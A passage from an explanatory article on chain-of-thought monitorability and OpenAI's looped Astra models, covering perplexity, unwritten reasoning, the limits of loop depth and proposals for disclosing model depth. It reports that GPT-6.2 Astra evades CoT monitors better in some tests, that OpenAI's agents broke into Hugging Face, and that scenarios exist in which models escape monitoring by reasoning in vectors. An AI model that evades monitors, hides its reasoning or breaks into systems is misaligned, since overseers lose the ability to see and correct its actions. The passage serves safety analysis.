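| Reinforcement learning | Can increase control over the CoT |
| Model-generated training data | Can increase control over the CoT |

In September, OpenAI researchers said they did not believe architectural changes caused the drop in monitorability, but the November study found that some such changes can contribute to one part of it. Both can be true if the changes in Astra were small. Still, the study makes it harder to dismiss the loop as a contributor simply because models were improving anyway.

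The finding on reinforcement learning differs from OpenAI's March 2026 result, in which more of this training reduced control over the CoT. Tomek Korbak, who worked on both the 2025 position paper and the November study, observed in September that control had risen during Astra's reinforcement learning, unlike in earlier models. The effect of reinforcement learning may depend on the tasks and on what the model can already do. Training on long tasks with messages and supervisors may give a model more reason to learn to manage its text than training only on mathematics, which gives it little.

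OpenAI calls both properties imperfect proxies for monitorability. A model that can solve a problem without writing may still write out its reasoning when it has room to, and a model that can avoid certain words on request may be unable to hide a motive. According to Inc. Russia, a business publication that summarised the study, in some of the tests models with more control over their reasoning were no better at evading monitors. OpenAI still concludes that the two proxies together indicate models will become harder to monitor through their CoT as they become more intelligent.

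Cost is an incentive in the same direction. Inc. Russia notes that OpenAI's earlier work found that a smaller model with long reasoning can sometimes match a stronger model with short reasoning and is easier to monitor. However, the smaller model needs more computation to do so, and a company that answers millions of requests pays for that computation each time.

None of this evidence isolates the contribution of Astra's loop. Redwood Research considers the cause of the decline unclear and the public evidence consistent with greater depth being a significant factor. OpenAI could come closer to isolating the loop's contribution by training two models on the same data, one with the loop and one without, and comparing them at equal perplexity. Perplexity needs to be matched because the loop might also lower it, in which case the loop's effect could be mistaken for that of better pretraining.

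### Perplexity and unwritten reasoning

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text that it has not seen. Developers usually report its logarithm, which is the average over all tokens of

−log p,

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which Pachocki wrote in November 2026, gives values for several generations of models. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports two more from the same essay. The last column below converts them into a typical probability for the correct token, assuming natural logarithms.

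| Model or stage | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began producing major mathematical results | about 0.76 | 47% |
| Range in which Pachocki expects further new abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% |

The pens problem suggests why lower perplexity might accompany better unwritten reasoning. Suppose a web page states the problem and gives the answer, 13, without any working. A model that gives "13" a probability of 10% has a loss of 2.30 on that token, and one that gives it 90% has a loss of 0.11. The second model has to do the whole calculation before it writes anything. People often leave out steps when they write, so a model that predicts their text well has to fill in many of those steps internally.

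*Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, a LessWrong post by draganover (2026), collects evidence that a base model's perplexity correlates strongly with the no-CoT capability of models built from it. The post argues that architectural improvements such as loops can add to the effect, and it calls on all frontier companies to publish the relationship for their own models, as OpenAI has done.

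A correlation across generations can't show how much of the change comes from pretraining, since later models also have more reinforcement learning, different data and sometimes different architectures. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* points out that GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 have similar perplexities in OpenAI's figures, although they belong to different generations. If they also did about equally well without CoT, that would support draganover's account, but if GPT-5.5 did much better, later training or architecture would have to explain the difference.

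The same figures show little improvement in perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. During that period OpenAI's models improved mainly because they learned to reason in writing, which also made them easier to monitor. Perplexity began to fall again with GPT-5.3. If draganover is right, monitoring was easier in those years partly because of a pause in pretraining progress that has now ended. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* also reports a concern that the shape of the curve may be an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI concedes that it had little unseen text to test on. The figures are also hard to compare between companies, because models that tokenize text differently get different scores.

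According to the Free Press Journal, Pachocki proposes that frontier developers agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would not exceed these limits until their ability to monitor models reached a specific milestone, such as a successor to CoT monitoring. Such limits would catch some growth in unwritten reasoning, but they could miss a loop that a developer adds after pretraining, for example by converting an existing model as *Closing the Loop* describes.

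### Why loops stay short

Alexander gives three reasons why no developer goes through the layers a thousand times, even if going through them twice helps.

First, a loop reuses the same parameters. A new layer gives the model more room for knowledge and new ways of processing it, whereas another turn applies what the model already has. Alexander compares looping to giving a mathematician more time instead of finding a better one. He asked the AI model Fable to estimate the gains, and its guesses, which are not measurements, were 0.03 of a GPT generation for doubling the layers through a loop and 0.25 for doubling them with real layers. Understanding AI is more favourable, suggesting that a 100-layer model that loops through its layers twice might reason nearly as well as a 200-layer model while needing less memory.

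The second reason is that extra passes through the loop leave less compute for writing tokens. Suppose a user's compute budget is 100,000 layer applications. A model that uses 100 per token can write 1,000 tokens, while one that uses 200 can write only 500. At some point, another written step helps more than another pass through the loop, and Alexander infers that OpenAI found the best balance at a few passes.

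Models learn to reason in words partly from text in which people write out their reasoning. No comparable collection of human thoughts exists in vector form, so a model would have to learn long latent reasoning without such examples.

*13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* adds that training time limits how deep a model can be. A deeper model takes longer to process each batch of text, and companies rarely let a training run last more than about six months. If depth determines the speed, doubling it halves the number of batches in the run. Larger batches make up for this only up to a point.

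The post's other technical objection, that recurrence prevents developers from training on all tokens in parallel, applies to models like Coconut but not to a simple loop. A looped transformer can run each pass of the loop on all positions at the same time. This is probably one reason a loop could reach a frontier model before other forms of latent reasoning.

These reasons all concern cost and convenience, and they could change. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* notes that companies once spent about 100 times as much computation on pretraining as on later training, but the gap has narrowed greatly. Recurrent models are at less of a disadvantage in later training, so this shift may make longer latent reasoning more attractive. But readable reasoning has commercial value, because customers use it to find out why a model ignored an instruction and developers use it to detect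 misuse.

### The amount, the precedent and the trend

The early alarm was partly about the amount of recurrent depth. According to Hashim, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, wrote that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project reacted with an expletive. He had helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario in which models escape human monitoring after they begin to reason in vectors.

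Pachocki's statement largely answered them on the amount of recurrence. Kokotajlo thanked him for keeping the depth low, and Greenblatt had already noted that The Information's article suggested limited recurrence. Alexander gives the argument behind Pachocki's position. OpenAI went from 48 layers in GPT-2 to 96 in GPT-3, and nobody objected on safety grounds. If a loop brings Astra to the equivalent of 180 layers, the implications for monitoring are the same as if OpenAI had built 180 separate layers.

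Redwood Research considers even a doubling of depth through looping significant, because it regards this as equivalent to years of ordinary growth. It finds that open models have not become much deeper in recent years, so looping could put a model well ahead of its competitors in depth.

The critics' stronger argument is that a short loop sets a precedent for longer ones. A developer who wants to double the depth of a conventional model has to add layers and train them. With a looped model, it may be enough to run the loop more times, which users of Geiping and colleagues' model can do after training. Greenblatt's main worry was that OpenAI would move from a short loop to models that reason almost entirely in vectors, whose actions would be harder to investigate. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, in July 2026, he and other outside investigators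 relied heavily on the agents' written reasoning to find out what had happened. If the agents had reasoned in vectors, the investigators would have had little more than a list of actions.

Hashim reports that some researchers think no company should sacrifice any monitorability for performance, even if the first step is small. Alexander's comparison with ordinary layers doesn't fully answer this objection, because adding layers could also reduce monitorability and companies might have been wrong to ignore it. But the comparison does show that it is hard to define which designs to rule out. A rule against loops would forbid a model that runs 60 layers twice but allow one with 120 separate layers, although both have the same depth.

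Both sides agree that CoT monitoring is becoming less reliable, but Pachocki attributes this to causes other than architecture. If he is right, removing the loop would not restore the lost reliability. OpenAI wrote in Astra's system card that it would not accept further degradation beyond a limit without new ways to demonstrate that its models are aligned. In November, it released GPT-6.2 Astra, which is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading CoT monitoring in some tests, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. OpenAI did not specify the limit in the system card, so outsiders can't tell how close the new model comes to it.

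Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety employees, including Korbak and Mikita Balesni, who had both worked on the 2025 position paper. According to Understanding AI, the three had been pressing for industry-wide commitments to keep AI reasoning monitorable. In an open letter, they argued that companies that rely on monitorability for safety should not pursue developments that reduce it further. Korbak believes he was fired for raising these concerns. OpenAI denies this and accuses the three of a serious breach of trust.

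Redwood Research proposes that companies disclose the depth of their models as a calculated number, which would settle at least the question of amount. A model that ran 60 layers twice would get about the same figure as one with 120 separate layers. Monitorability tests, by contrast, need a finished model, and their results depend on the choice of tasks.

Redwood Research thinks the most important figure is the maximum depth used in practice, because some models can vary how many times they loop from one question to the next. It would also like to know how depth is distributed across ordinary use and how deep a model could go while still working well. The last figure would address Greenblatt's worry by showing how much further a company could extend a loop it has already built. Redwood Research also suggests that companies disclose when they train a shallow model on the outputs of a deep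 one, because the shallow model might inherit some of the deep model's dangers.
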